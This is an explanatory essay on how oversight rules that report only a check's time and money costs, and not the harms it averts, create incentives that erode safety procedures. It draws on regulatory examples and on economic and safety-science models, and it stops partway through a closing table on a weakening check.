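# Oversight rules that report only their costs, and the incentives they create

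## What does it mean for an oversight rule to report only its costs?

Many institutions have safety procedures, which are checks, reviews or tests that must come out right before a risky step can go ahead. For example, a surgical team confirms the patient's identity before the first incision, a drug regulator reads the trial data before a company may sell a medicine, and an AI company tests a new model before releasing it.

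Safety procedures take time and money, which are easy to record. The harms they prevent, or averted harms, are harder to record because identifying them depends on what would have happened without the procedure, if the same patient had gone into surgery or the same drug had gone on sale with nobody checking. This alternative course of events is usually called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so any count of averted harms is an inference.

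Laws and house policies often require the people who run a safety procedure to report on it. Sometimes this is a one-sided report, meaning a required or routine record of the time or money the procedure takes, with no matching record of what it prevented. The fear is that such a report leads to erosion, the gradual shortening, skipping or weakening of a safety procedure without a decision that the risk has fallen. A regulator that drops a test because the hazard behind it has disappeared has made that decision, so the change is ordinary reform. It is erosion, even if no harm follows, when reviewers facing a deadline start reading the company's summary instead of the raw data without deciding that the risk has fallen.

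### Four outcomes, and the traces they leave

A check either passes a case or stops it, and the case is in fact either safe or dangerous. That gives four outcomes.

| | The check passes it | The check stops it |
|---|---|---|
| **The case is safe** | Nothing happens. The record shows the minutes the check took. | A false alarm. The record shows a delay or a cancellation, and no harm follows. |
| **The case is dangerous** | A missed harm. It becomes visible once it strikes, sometimes years later. | A correct stop. The record shows a delay or a cancellation, and no harm follows. |

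Delay appears in all four cells because even a case that passes has to wait for the check. The problem is that the two entries in the right-hand column are the same.

Statisticians have met this problem in other settings and call it selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have failed to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a microlending company that had repayment data only for the applications its loan officers approved, because refused applicants had no loan to repay.

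In D'Amour's notation, $D=1$ if the officer refuses the loan and $D=0$ if the officer grants it. $Y(0)=1$ if the borrower would default on a loan and $Y(0)=0$ if the borrower would repay. The company's records contain $Y(0)$ only for cases with $D=0$, so the company can't tell from them whether a refusal prevented a default ($Y(0)=1$) or turned away a borrower who would have repaid ($Y(0)=0$).

This makes it harder to test the effect of relaxing a check than of tightening one. As D'Amour points out, the company could easily test a stricter rule on its old files, because the officers had granted every loan the stricter rule would have refused, and the outcomes were known. It could not test a more generous rule in the same way, because it had no outcomes on file for the extra loans, and the range of possible answers widens in proportion to their number. A hospital or regulator thinking of shortening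 a safety procedure has the same problem, because its records don't show what would happen to the cases a shorter check would let through.

Some checks make their benefits easier to see. If a surgical team pauses and discovers that the wrong patient is on the table, everyone in the room knows the pause was correct. A regulator that rejects a drug usually gets no such confirmation. Rejection hides the benefits of a good drug as thoroughly as the harms of a bad one. People who think regulators are too slow start from the benefits patients missed.

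In whole societies, this effect is called the preparedness paradox. Good preparation keeps the damage small, which then makes the preparation look unnecessary.

### Ten minutes, ten thousand times

A check might add 10 minutes to each of 10,000 cases a year and cut the number of serious harms from 10 to 5. The added time is 100,000 minutes, or about 1,667 hours. A one-sided report on this check would list those hours but leave out the five harms prevented.

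With both columns filled in, we can see that the check takes about 333 hours for each harm it averts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. Most people would spend that time to prevent a death, and fewer would spend it to prevent an extra week in hospital. A report that lists only the hours doesn't let readers make that judgment, and it encourages managers to shorten the check. A manager who halves it to five minutes can report 833 hours saved. If harms then rise, they will be recorded later in another document, and people may never connect them to the change.

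It might seem that the manager could simply compare the number of harms before and after the check came in. With numbers this small that works badly. If harms strike independently of one another, at an average of 10 a year without the check and 5 a year with it, then about one time in eight the year with the check will show at least as many harms as the year without. The check has halved the danger and the tally says it did nothing. Several years of data would help, but by then staff, equipment and patients have changed too. (There are better ways of estimating averted harms, all of them resting on assumptions that people can dispute.)

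False alarms make the check's benefit even harder to see. Suppose the check stops five dangerous cases and 45 safe ones. Staff see 50 stopped cases, and nothing goes wrong in any of them. A critic who called all 50 false alarms would be wrong about only five, and nothing in the records would contradict the claim.

### Three routes to a one-sided record

Three quite different situations produce a record like this, and people tend to run them together.

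In the plainest case, a law requires figures on delay and nothing else. In the *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act*, the U.S. Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to set a milestone schedule for each kind of application. If the staff miss the date for a final safety evaluation, their head must inform the commissioners within 30 days. Once the evaluation is 90 days late, the NRC must send committees of Congress "a detailed explanation accounting for the delay", with a plan for finishing. At least every three years, it must also revise its schedules to make them as efficient as is "reasonably achievable". Under the schedules in force since May 2025, the NRC allows 18 months for a new reactor licence and 12 for a renewal. Congress did address safety elsewhere in the Act, by letting the NRC lift a cap on reactor operators' annual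 fees if the cap might compromise its safety mission. The subsection on reporting has no similar provision. Under it, the NRC does not have to report what flaws its staff found during a late evaluation, or whether they needed the extra months to find them.

American agencies have a similar duty to report on their environmental reviews. They have one year to complete a shorter environmental assessment and two for a full impact statement, and each year they must list for Congress the reviews that ran over and explain why. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, compiles the answers and describes the arrangement in *NEPA Deadlines and Timelines Reports*. Its table lists the agency, project, starting date, deadline, "Explanation for missed deadline" and expected completion date, but has no column for what a review found. For example, the design of repairs to a Coast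 Guard station at Tillamook changed when the assessment was nearly finished, and the assessment missed its November 2024 deadline. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has review-time goals, under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA).

In other cases, the rule-maker asks for both costs and benefits, but only the costs are given in numbers. Since 1993, Executive Order 12866 has told American agencies to "assess all costs and benefits" of a planned rule. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its pollution limits for new gas turbines, tightening them for some and loosening them for others. A pollution limit is a standing rule rather than a check on single cases, but the accounting problem is the same. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) estimates that the tighter limits will cost $19.4 million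 through 2032, discounted at 3 percent a year, and that the looser ones will save between $53.2 million and $106.4 million. Its chapter on costs also estimates the change in tons of pollutant. The chapter on health describes asthma, bronchitis and premature death but gives no dollar figures for them, because EPA is "no longer monetizing benefits" from reductions in fine particles and ozone. The analysis therefore leaves out the dollar value of both the health gains from the tighter limits and the harm from the looser ones.

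EPA's reasons have some merit. Its older method multiplied each ton of pollution by a national average value, although the harm from a ton depends on who lives downwind and on local atmospheric chemistry. EPA believes the resulting point estimates gave the public a false sense of precision. In *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (Axios, 2026), a spokesperson says that declining to put a price on health does not mean ignoring it, and EPA says it will resume pricing health effects once its models are good enough. The executive order itself allows effects that are hard to quantify to be described in words. Critics at Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, call EPA's arguments unsupported and the outcome "an unbalanced assessment of impacts". Whoever is right about the science, the analysis gives readers a dollar total for the costs but only a written description of the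 health benefits.

One-sided accounts like this existed before 2026, and they don't require hostile intent. A separate statute requires the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to estimate the costs and benefits of federal rules each year "to the extent feasible". For fiscal 2023, OMB's *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025) covered 58 rules from executive agencies. Nineteen had money figures for both costs and benefits, ten for costs alone, and one for benefits alone. (Most of the rest transferred money, as changes to Medicare payments do.) OMB explains that even health effects, which can be measured in principle, are often hard to quantify in practice. But the number of major rules with estimates of both costs and benefits rose steadily over the four years to fiscal 2023, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Digesting the Federal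 Government's Annual Report on the Benefits and Costs*.

The last situation involves a management habit rather than a reporting law. Hospitals have long tracked whether the first operation of the day starts on time. *Root causes of first-case start time delays for elective surgical procedures*, a study of hospitals in Ethiopia, lists shorter waits and fewer cancellations among the benefits of punctual starts. When an operation starts late, staff enter a delay code that gives the reason. *Addressing Late-arriving Surgeons in Support of First-case On-time Starts* describes an American hospital that attached penalties to these codes. A surgeon who was late for more than 20 percent of first cases over any three months could lose access to first-case slots for at least another three months. The codes were also biased. During earlier drives against lateness, staff had entered more delays under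 "medication delay" or "patient/family initiated", which was less confrontational than blaming the surgeon.

Each case needs a different remedy. Only a legislature can amend the nuclear statute, but EPA could restore its dollar figures under the existing order, and a hospital could add a column to its log next week.

### Accident reports record something else

Regulated industries do already file many reports about safety. The NRC, for example, answers to Congress on accidents as well as on delay. Each year it must describe "abnormal occurrences", incidents it judges significant for public health or safety. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* for fiscal 2025 describes nine.

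Incident reporting of this kind records harms and mishaps that happened. In the table of four outcomes, it covers the missed harms, along with accidents that no check was meant to catch. Together with the delay report, it shows Congress how long the reviews took and what went wrong anyway. But when a reviewer sends back a dangerous design, the two reports show only the delay. The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, regarded the reporting of accidents and injuries as the minimum an organisation needs. A low count, though, may mean either that the safety procedure is working or that there was little danger in the first place, so people who want the procedure shorter can cite the same count as people who want it kept.

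### Does the report do the damage?

Safety procedures might weaken just as fast without one-sided reports, so it doesn't yet follow that such reports weaken them.

Reason argued that when money, people and time are short, organisations tend to favour production over safety, and he gave two causes. Effort put into production has fairly certain results, whereas effort put into safety does not, at least in the short run, because chance plays a large part in accidents. Feedback about production is also quick and clear, while feedback about safety is "largely negative, intermittent, often deceptive". Neither cause depends on a rule that reports only costs. In one of his cases, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The crew was overworked and too small, and management was pressing hard to keep to the schedule at Dover.

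One explanation is that the report itself causes erosion. It makes official the imbalance in feedback that Reason described, by giving superiors a number they can use to compare and punish. If so, when two institutions are under equal pressure and only one has to file such a report, that one should see more erosion, and adding a record of averted harms should slow it. The other explanation is that competition and tight budgets cause both the erosion and the report. On this view, institutions under pressure to go faster start counting delay, but they would have cut corners anyway.

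A simple comparison between institutions that file these reports and institutions that do not won't show whether the reporting itself shortens reviews. Legislatures tend to demand delay figures from agencies they already consider too slow, so the reports usually coincide with other pressure to speed up. The legislature may also be right that an agency is too slow, in which case a full account of costs and averted harms would have justified some of the shortening anyway.

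## Why would a one-sided report change what people do?

A delay figure changes what the people running a check do only if it affects something they care about, such as their pay, their prospects or their peace and quiet. Economists have models for each of these, but they didn't design them for safety procedures, so the models need some adapting and in places fit poorly.

### Rewarding the part of the job you can count

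Older economic models of pay mostly assumed that a worker had a single task. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer could measure. One of their examples was the American debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a flat salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure.

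In the model, effort is tiring, and each extra unit is more tiring than the last. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured output, and the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task based on what leaves them best off. The result depends mainly on whether effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring. If it does, a higher rate for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The employer can't pay for the unmeasured task because they can't count its output, so they can encourage it only by paying less for the measured one.

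The argument also depends on people doing some work that nobody pays them for. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point. Otherwise people would do no unpaid checking, and a speed bonus could not reduce it.

### A reviewer with two things to do

Take a reviewer who chooses how much effort to put into speed, $s$, and into checking, $k$. (Zero speed means the ordinary pace here, not a standstill.) Each unit of speed brings a reward $b$, which could be a bonus, a line in a performance plan or just an easier meeting with the boss. Nobody rewards checking, but the reviewer takes a pride in it worth 1 per unit. The effort costs $\tfrac12(s^2+k^2)+\tfrac12 sk$, where the last term is there because speed and checking compete. So the reviewer picks $s$ and $k$ to make this as large as possible:

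$$bs + k - \tfrac12(s^2+k^2) - \tfrac12 sk$$

The reviewer adds effort to each task until the next bit costs as much as it brings in, which gives two equations:

$$s + \tfrac12 k = b, \qquad k + \tfrac12 s = 1$$

For rewards $b$ between 0.5 and 2, the solution is $s=(4b-2)/3$ and $k=(4-2b)/3$. Below 0.5, the formula gives a negative speed, so the reviewer stays at $s=0$ and $k=1$.

| Reward for speed, $b$ | Speed, $s$ | Checking, $k$ |
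|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

Small rewards for hurrying have no effect. For a reviewer already checking at level 1, starting to hurry adds 0.5 per unit in strain, and a reward below 0.5 doesn't make up for that. Above 0.5, every 0.1 added to the reward reduces checking by about 0.07, until the reviewer stops checking at a reward of $b=2$. The reviewer stops because hurrying has made checking too much of a strain, even though they take as much pride in checking as before and nobody has decided that the cases are any safer.

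When $b=0$, a one-sided report distorts nothing. A hospital can log delays for years, but if nobody gains or loses by the log, it has no effect in the model.

The result also depends heavily on the term $\tfrac12 sk$. If we delete it, speed and checking no longer compete, and checking stays at 1 however large the reward. If we make it negative, each task makes the other easier, and checking rises from 1.33 with no reward to 2 at $b=1$. This is plausible, since well-ordered files make a review quicker and errors easier to spot. A manager who thinks a deadline has made everyone more careful may therefore be right, but the only way to find out is to look at what happened to the checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly argue that the case for rewarding teachers for test scores is stronger if teaching the basics makes it easier to teach higher skills.

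Stronger professional pride raises the reward needed to reduce checking, but it doesn't slow the decline once it starts. If the reviewer's pride in checking is worth 3 per unit instead of 1, checking starts at 3 and begins to fall only when the reward passes 1.5. Checking then falls at the same rate as before.

A penalty for missed harms has the same effect as extra pride, provided that better checking lowers the reviewer's expected penalty. If each unit of checking lowers that penalty by 1, the reviewer checks just as much until the reward for speed reaches 1. But some missed harms take years to surface, and by then the reviewer may have changed jobs. A severe penalty that will probably fall on somebody else adds very little to $k$.

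All of this describes a single choice made once, and leaves out what people learn from one year to the next.

### Paying nothing for speed

Holmstrom and Milgrom don't conclude that employers should find some way to measure everything. Often, in their model, the best reply is to stop rewarding the part they can measure. If the measure of speed is accurate, the best reward in the case above is

$$b^* = B_s - \tfrac12 B_k$$

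where $B_s$ and $B_k$ are what a unit of speed and a unit of checking are worth to the public. If the answer comes out at 0.5 or less, the employer may as well offer no reward.

Say speed is worth 2 per unit and checking 3. An employer who thought only about speed would set the reward for speed at 2 and get no checking. The total benefit, after subtracting the reviewer's effort and adding the reviewer's satisfaction, would be 2. With no reward for speed, the reviewer keeps to the ordinary pace and checks at level 1, and the total is 3.5. A reward of 1 gives 3.33. But if checking is worth only 1 per unit, the best reward is 1.5, and the reviewer should cut checking from 1 to 0.33. People who think a safety procedure is mostly wasted effort can accept this model in full. They disagree with the procedure's defenders about $B_k$, the value of a unit of checking.

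Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of home remodelling contracts, which seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial builders' contracts often include one. They attribute the difference to commercial work being more standardised, which lets the buyer specify and monitor its quality, whereas a homeowner can't write attention to detail into a contract. In one version of their model, the builder divides a single pool of effort between measured and unmeasured tasks, and the job is worthless without some unmeasured effort. They prove that any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads the builder to put all the effort into punctuality, so a flat fee is better than any bonus. Another explanation they mention is that homeowners keep changing the design and so would cancel the deadline anyway.

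The cited evidence for muted rewards comes from electronics sales and fast food. Electronics firms tend to employ their own salespeople, rather than independent agents, where it is hard to measure what each person sells. Fast-food franchisees pay royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and keep the rest, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentive. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither involves anything like a safety check.

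Another remedy in the paper is to split the job, making one person responsible for everything that is easy to measure and another for everything that isn't. A hospital could make a scheduling coordinator responsible for punctuality instead of the surgical team. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that this has limits, because a worker can often trade speed against attention to detail within a single task. For example, one reviewer can't be responsible for reading a trial file quickly and another for reading it carefully.

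Muting the reward also works only if whoever designs the job controls the reward. The chairman of the American nuclear regulator could promise staff that nobody will be penalized for a late review, but Congress, which sets the agency's budget, would still receive an explanation of the delay.

### Seeing the decision without the result

Many officials earn no bonuses and care more about what their superiors think of them. Prat's model in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) leaves out pay. The expert in it wants only to look able, and neither the expert nor the superior knows at the start whether the expert is able.

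Prat gives a numerical example that adapts easily to a safety review. Half of all designs are safe and half of all reviewers are able. An able reviewer recognises every safe design but judges a dangerous one correctly only half the time. A weak reviewer is right half the time on both kinds. The reviewer either passes the design or sends it back, and the superior later learns whether that decision was right.

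If the superior learns only whether the decision was right, the best way for reviewers to look competent is to be right, so they follow their own judgement. On average, they will pass six of eight safe designs and send back four of eight dangerous ones, making ten correct decisions out of 16.

If the superior also sees the decision, a correct pass raises the probability that the reviewer is able from one half to two thirds. A mistaken pass or a correct refusal leaves it at one half, because able reviewers are no better than weak ones at judging dangerous designs. A mistaken refusal drops it to zero, because an able reviewer never refuses a safe design. Passing a design is therefore at least as good for the reviewer's reputation as refusing it, whether it is safe or dangerous, so a reviewer with doubts has a strong incentive to pass it anyway. Once every reviewer does this, all eight dangerous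 designs go through and only eight of the 16 decisions are correct. The superior also learns nothing about who is able, because all reviewers make the same decision.

The superior in this example eventually learns the results. If the superior never learned them, the incentive to conform would be stronger. The superior would put the chance that a reviewer who acts on honest judgement is able at three fifths after a pass and one third after a refusal, and no later discovery could correct either estimate. As Prat puts it, "Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure." In the general version of the model, the more reliably a superior observes consequences, the more openness about actions the superior can safely allow. A delay report, by contrast, makes the action visible long before the consequences.

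This doesn't settle which way reviewers will be biased. They do whatever their superiors expect an able reviewer to do. If able reviewers were known for spotting dangerous designs, everyone would send back too many. Even in the example, sending everything back can be stable if the superior would think less of anyone who passed a design. A delay report produces haste only if superiors take a quick review as a sign of competence. That's plausible in an agency under attack for slowness, but much less so just after a disaster.

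The result also fails when ability shows up fairly evenly across safe and dangerous designs. If able reviewers mistook at most a quarter of dangerous designs for safe ones, instead of half, reviewers would still judge honestly when the superior could see every decision, and the superior would benefit by learning sooner who was able. So Prat gives no general argument for secrecy. The paper's real-world evidence is also slight. In one comparison, American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though professionals who ask managers to explain their strategy oversee the pension funds, while mutual fund investors mostly look at returns.

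*Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) shows that letting superiors see the results too can backfire when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, as it usually does in safety work. Suppose a design has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and passing a dangerous design does 50 times the damage of sending back a safe one. If sending back a safe design does 1 unit of damage, the expected damage is 5 units from passing this design and 0.9 from sending it back, so the reviewer should send it back. But a reviewer who wants to be proved right will pass it, because that will look like the correct decision nine times in ten. Showing superiors the outcome strengthens that wish, which makes the reviewer more likely to pass the design.

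### Officials who would rather not hear complaints

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) adds an outside party, a company that gains from lenient decisions and can complain about strict ones. The official in the model is a utility regulator who wants to do the right thing but also wants a good reputation among future employers and fellow professionals. "Minimal squawk" is the policy of keeping the company quiet.

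The company's costs are equally likely to be low or high. The regulator should be tough on prices if they are low and generous if they are high. The company knows its costs, but the regulator gets only a hint, which is more accurate for an able regulator than for a weak one. Regulators know which kind they are, but outsiders don't. The company then commits to a publicity policy, and its best policy is to expose mistaken tough decisions and keep silent about generous ones.

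Suppose an able regulator reads the hint correctly 90 percent of the time and a weak one 60 percent. If both follow their hints, outsiders learn nothing from a generous decision and put the chance that the regulator is able at 0.5. They raise it to 0.6 after a tough decision that proves correct and cut it to 0.2 after one that proves mistaken. A weak regulator who is tough can therefore expect $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.2=0.44$, which is worse than the 0.5 from being generous. An able one can expect 0.56 and so gains from being tough, while the weak one has a reason to be generous to avoid being tested.

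When a weak regulator gets a hint of low costs, being tough makes the right decision 20 percentage points more likely but lowers the regulator's reputation by 0.06. With these figures, a weak regulator starts to be generous some of the time only when reputation matters more than about 3.3 times as much as the satisfaction of a correct decision. Even then, the weak regulator isn't always generous, because if only able regulators were ever tough, a weak one could pass as able by being tough.

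In safety terms, the tough decision in Leaver's model is to stop or delay a case, and the company complains about false alarms but keeps quiet about missed harms. A delay report seems to serve the same purpose as those complaints, but in this model it would do harm only when someone can add good evidence that the delay was pointless. Outsiders already see every decision, and the bias appears only when the company can prove that a tough decision was wrong. If it can prove nothing, all regulators follow their hints. A bare list of late reviews isn't proof, and a company often can't show that a delayed design was safe. Prat's reviewers can be swayed by a bare list because their ability shows more on one kind of case than on the other, whereas Leaver's regulators are equally accurate on both.

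The bias disappears if outsiders learn the truth about generous decisions as well as tough ones, because a weak regulator can then no longer avoid exposure by being generous. Leaver's remedies therefore include helping groups with the opposite interest, such as consumers, to complain publicly, and having independent auditors publicise good decisions along with mistakes.

There is some evidence that regulators behave like this. In a working version of the same paper, Leaver (2007) studied 99 American electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. When a utility's costs fall, its state commission ought to open a review and cut its prices, which the utility won't like. Commissioners on short terms need their next job sooner, so they should be more anxious to avoid a quarrel. Where costs had fallen most, the chance of a review was about 12 percentage points higher with a six-year term than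 with a five-year term. Where costs had risen most, there was no difference. An extra year was also associated with household bills about $20 a year lower. But commissioners with longer terms also have more time to learn the job, and Leaver couldn't fully separate the two explanations. The records often didn't show whether the utility or the commission had asked for the review. Because the study compared lengths of term, it tests whether officials avoid quarrels, but not whether a reporting rule makes them do so.

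Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. Agencies learn about bad decisions mostly from complaints, and people who wrongly get what they want don't complain, so officials give in. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* describes how Prendergast applied this to the Los Angeles police, who after January 1998 began investigating every complaint, up from 50 to 70 percent. Complaints rose from 1,912 in 1997 to 5,280 in 1999, and dismissals rose from an average of 13 a year to 55 in 1998. Narcotics arrests halved between 1998 and 2001, and officers took to what Prendergast calls "drive and wave". Shootings involving officers also fell by 45 percent in 1998, which many residents would count as a success. The case illustrates the idea but is a weak test of it, because it covers one city with no comparison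 group, during years when gang violence was rising.

Prendergast argues in *Consumers and Agency Problems* (2002) that complaints improve decisions when the people complaining want the same thing as the employer, and can make them worse when they don't. A patient who complains that nobody asked about allergies wants what the hospital wants, but a surgeon who complains about the wait may not. The hospital staff who logged surgeons' late arrivals as "medication delay" were avoiding that second kind of complaint. Prendergast advises agencies to ignore some legitimate complaints and to look harder at an official nobody ever complains about.

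### Punishing missed harms as well

Blame for delay pushes people to hurry. Blame for missed harms counters that pressure, but it can also make people too cautious. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, models a regulator whom outsiders will judge for both kinds of mistake once the truth is known. The regulator doesn't know the odds that a product is good, so it guards against the worst criticism it could face. Approval can be partial, where $y=1$ is full approval at once, $y=0$ is no approval, and anything in between is a delay or a limit on where the product is sold.

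Call the worst possible criticism for fully approving a bad product $A$, and for fully withholding a good one $G$. If criticism grows in proportion to the mistake, the regulator faces at worst $yA$ or $(1-y)G$, whichever is larger. The safest choice makes them equal:

$$y = \frac{G}{A+G}$$

When criticism is equal on both sides, the regulator approves halfway, even if no new evidence is coming. If critics punish a missed harm four times as severely, approval falls from a half to a fifth. The delay produces no information and only limits blame. This is quite close to what critics of slow regulators say happens.

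The formula assumes that everyone learns the truth whatever the regulator decides. That might happen if a product refused in one country goes on sale in another, but otherwise it's a strong assumption. Taken at face value, the formula implies that regulators who answer only for delay ($A=0$) approve everything at once, and those who answer only for missed harms ($G=0$) approve nothing until the truth comes out by itself.

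## How does a safety procedure wear down over time?

A safety procedure erodes over months or years, so people can see the results of one cut before they make the next. Those results can look good for a long time, even after the cuts have gone too far, and people often take them as a reason to cut more.

### Better before worse

The fullest model of this process comes from research on factories. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) asked why so many companies abandon improvement programmes that work. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries including chemicals, oil, cars and semiconductors. The title quotes an engineer at a car company.

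In their model, a factory's output depends on how many hours people work and on capability, which is how much each hour yields. Capability builds up slowly through maintenance, training and tracing the causes of faults. If people stop doing those things, capability slowly wears away.

When output falls below target, managers can press people to work harder or invest in capability. Working harder raises output at once, but only while the extra effort lasts. Investing in capability raises the output of every later hour of work, but it takes months in a simple process and years in a complicated one, and it sometimes fails. Repenning and Sterman draw each response as a feedback loop because it closes the shortfall that prompted it.

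The two loops draw on the same hours. People can skip breaks and stay late for a while, but after that they have to take time from maintenance and training. Repenning and Sterman call this the shortcuts loop. The time saved goes straight into production, and output rises because capability hasn't fallen yet. A supervisor who puts off maintenance gets a "grace period" of higher output and lower costs.

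A fourth loop, reinvestment, determines what happens next. As neglected machines break down, output drops below target again, managers push harder, and people have even less time for maintenance. The loop can also improve performance, since reliable machines leave people more time to improve them. In most of the companies studied, it made things worse, leading to what Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap.

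Suppose a worker spends 36 hours a week producing 10 units an hour and four hours on maintenance, for 360 units a week. If the worker spends those four hours on production instead, output rises to 400, but the hourly yield then falls 2 percent a month. Output stays above 360 for five months, then drops below it in the sixth. If a manager then restores the four hours of maintenance, output immediately drops to about 319 and takes time to recover. The multitask model of the reviewer had no such delay.

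Only part of this carries over to safety procedures. In a factory, a neglected machine eventually slows production, so the figure that managers watch gets worse. A surgical team that stops asking about allergies doesn't get any slower, so its punctuality figures stay better indefinitely. The loss appears only as harm to a patient, which somebody else records. Both cases have a quick gain and a delayed loss, but the safety procedure has the same downward spiral only where missed harms make more work for reviewers, for example when they have to drop new cases to investigate an old one that went wrong.

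### Learning the wrong lesson

Repenning and Sterman argue that managers don't work this out for themselves because they see the output but can't see everything people did to produce it.

Say a manager needs six more hours of productive work per person each week and assumes people are slacking. Under pressure, each person gets two of those hours by cutting breaks and the other four by cutting training, maintenance and problem-solving. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth and concludes that each person had been wasting six hours a week, three times the true figure. When capability later falls, the manager remembers that pressure worked last time and applies more of it.

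Staff often make this worse by hiding what they have cut. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped somebody else's faults would be discovered first. Companies also tend to promote people who rescue troubled projects, and those people then promote others like themselves.

Someone reading a one-sided report is much like that manager. If reviews get faster after a new deadline, the reader can't tell whether reviewers stopped wasting time or stopped reading the raw data. Both may be true, as in the example. Critics of slow agencies are right that pressure often uncovers real slack, but it is a mistake to assume that the whole gain comes from cutting it.

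### Two companies that reversed the decline

In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont compared its maintenance with that of the industry's best performers and found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more per dollar of plant, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 percent less of the time. Repenning and Sterman trace this kind of result to cost-cutting that began with the 1973 oil crisis. Managers have to repair broken pumps, so when budgets shrink, they cut preventive maintenance instead. More pumps then break, and repairing them leaves mechanics less time for prevention.

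A team at Du Pont turned the model into a role-playing game in which staff ran an imaginary plant. Players who cut preventive maintenance did well for a while and then had more and more breakdowns. About 1,200 people had played by the end of 1992. At plants that adopted the programme, the average time between pump failures rose by 12 percent with each doubling of operating experience, against 5 percent at 23 comparable plants that didn't. Direct maintenance costs fell by 20 percent on average at the plants with the programme and rose by 7 percent at the others.

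BP's refinery at Lima, Ohio, began using the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, which managers had expected because they had seen it happen in the game. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents fell to a quarter of their earlier level. One team stopped the refinery burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Members of the team had known how to do this for eight years, and the fix took two weeks and cost $5,000.

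These results are good, but nobody assigned plants to the programme at random, and plants with keener managers might have improved anyway. The Lima staff were also working under a threat of closure from 1996 until another company agreed to buy the refinery in 1998. Still, the team in the butane case had believed that they had no time for improvements and couldn't make a difference, and a lack of knowledge or money doesn't easily explain the case.

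The success at Du Pont was also fragile. A member of the team predicted that once the problems declined, the company would take people off the work and the problems would return. Company-wide cost-cutting later shrank the staff and limited the programme's growth.

### Drifting towards the edge

A safety procedure can weaken even if no manager sets a bad target. Rasmussen, who worked on industrial safety for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, describes in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) how this can happen when everyone is just trying to do their job cheaply and without too much strain.

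He pictures work as movement inside a space with three edges. The business fails beyond the first edge, the workload becomes intolerable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. People have a good deal of freedom inside the space, because no set of rules covers every local circumstance, and they are always trying small variations. Managers push the work away from the first edge by looking for savings, and staff move it away from the second by finding easier ways to do things. Over time, both pressures carry it towards the limit of safe performance.

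People might stop in time if they could see that limit. Dangerous plants usually have several layers of protection, so that a single failure doesn't cause an accident. But Rasmussen points out that skipping one layer has no visible effect. Whether it is dangerous depends on what people elsewhere have skipped.

For instance, suppose a plant has 20 dangerous cases a year and three independent checks, each of which misses one dangerous case in ten. All three checks will miss the same case about once in 50 years. If one check lapses completely, that becomes once in five years, and the staff could easily go several years without learning that anything had changed. If a second lapses, the plant can expect two accidents a year. Dropping the second check adds ten times as many accidents as dropping the first, even though each decision removes only one check.

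The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which Reason also discussed, is one of Rasmussen's main cases. He traces the capsizing at Zeebrugge to choices about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, passenger numbers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. People in different departments made these choices at different times, and none of them could easily see the whole. Rasmussen thought that if the last error hadn't caused an accident like this one, another ordinary slip very likely would have later.

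He reached this view by studying disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, and that is its main weakness. Accident reports can't show how many organisations faced the same pressures but stopped well short of an accident. The model also doesn't specify how fast the drift happens, so it is hard to test.

Rasmussen also did not think that every departure from the rules was a bad sign. Even nuclear operators regularly modify their instructions, often for sensible reasons, and civil servants can go on strike by following every rule. Finding that hospital staff depart from a written checklist therefore does not by itself show that the procedure is eroding.

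In Rasmussen's model, reporting only a rule's costs would add to the pressure for savings. A safety campaign counteracts that pressure, but only while someone keeps it up. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the limit of safe work lies and let them practise working near it. He thought this could also make work more efficient, because wide safety margins tend to shrink unpredictably under pressure.

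### Six quiet quarters

A simple calculation shows how long a weakening check can go without an accident. Imagine that an organisation trims a check by 10 percent of its current strength after every quarter without an accident. With the full check, the risk of an accident is 2 percent a quarter. With no check at all it would be 20 percent, and in between it rises in a straight line. If $s$ is the strength of the check, from 0 to 1, the quarterly risk is

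$$r = 0.20 - 0.18s$$

| Quarter | Strength of check | Risk in the quarter | Chance of no accident by its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.0% | 98% |
| 2 | 90% | 3.8% | 94% |
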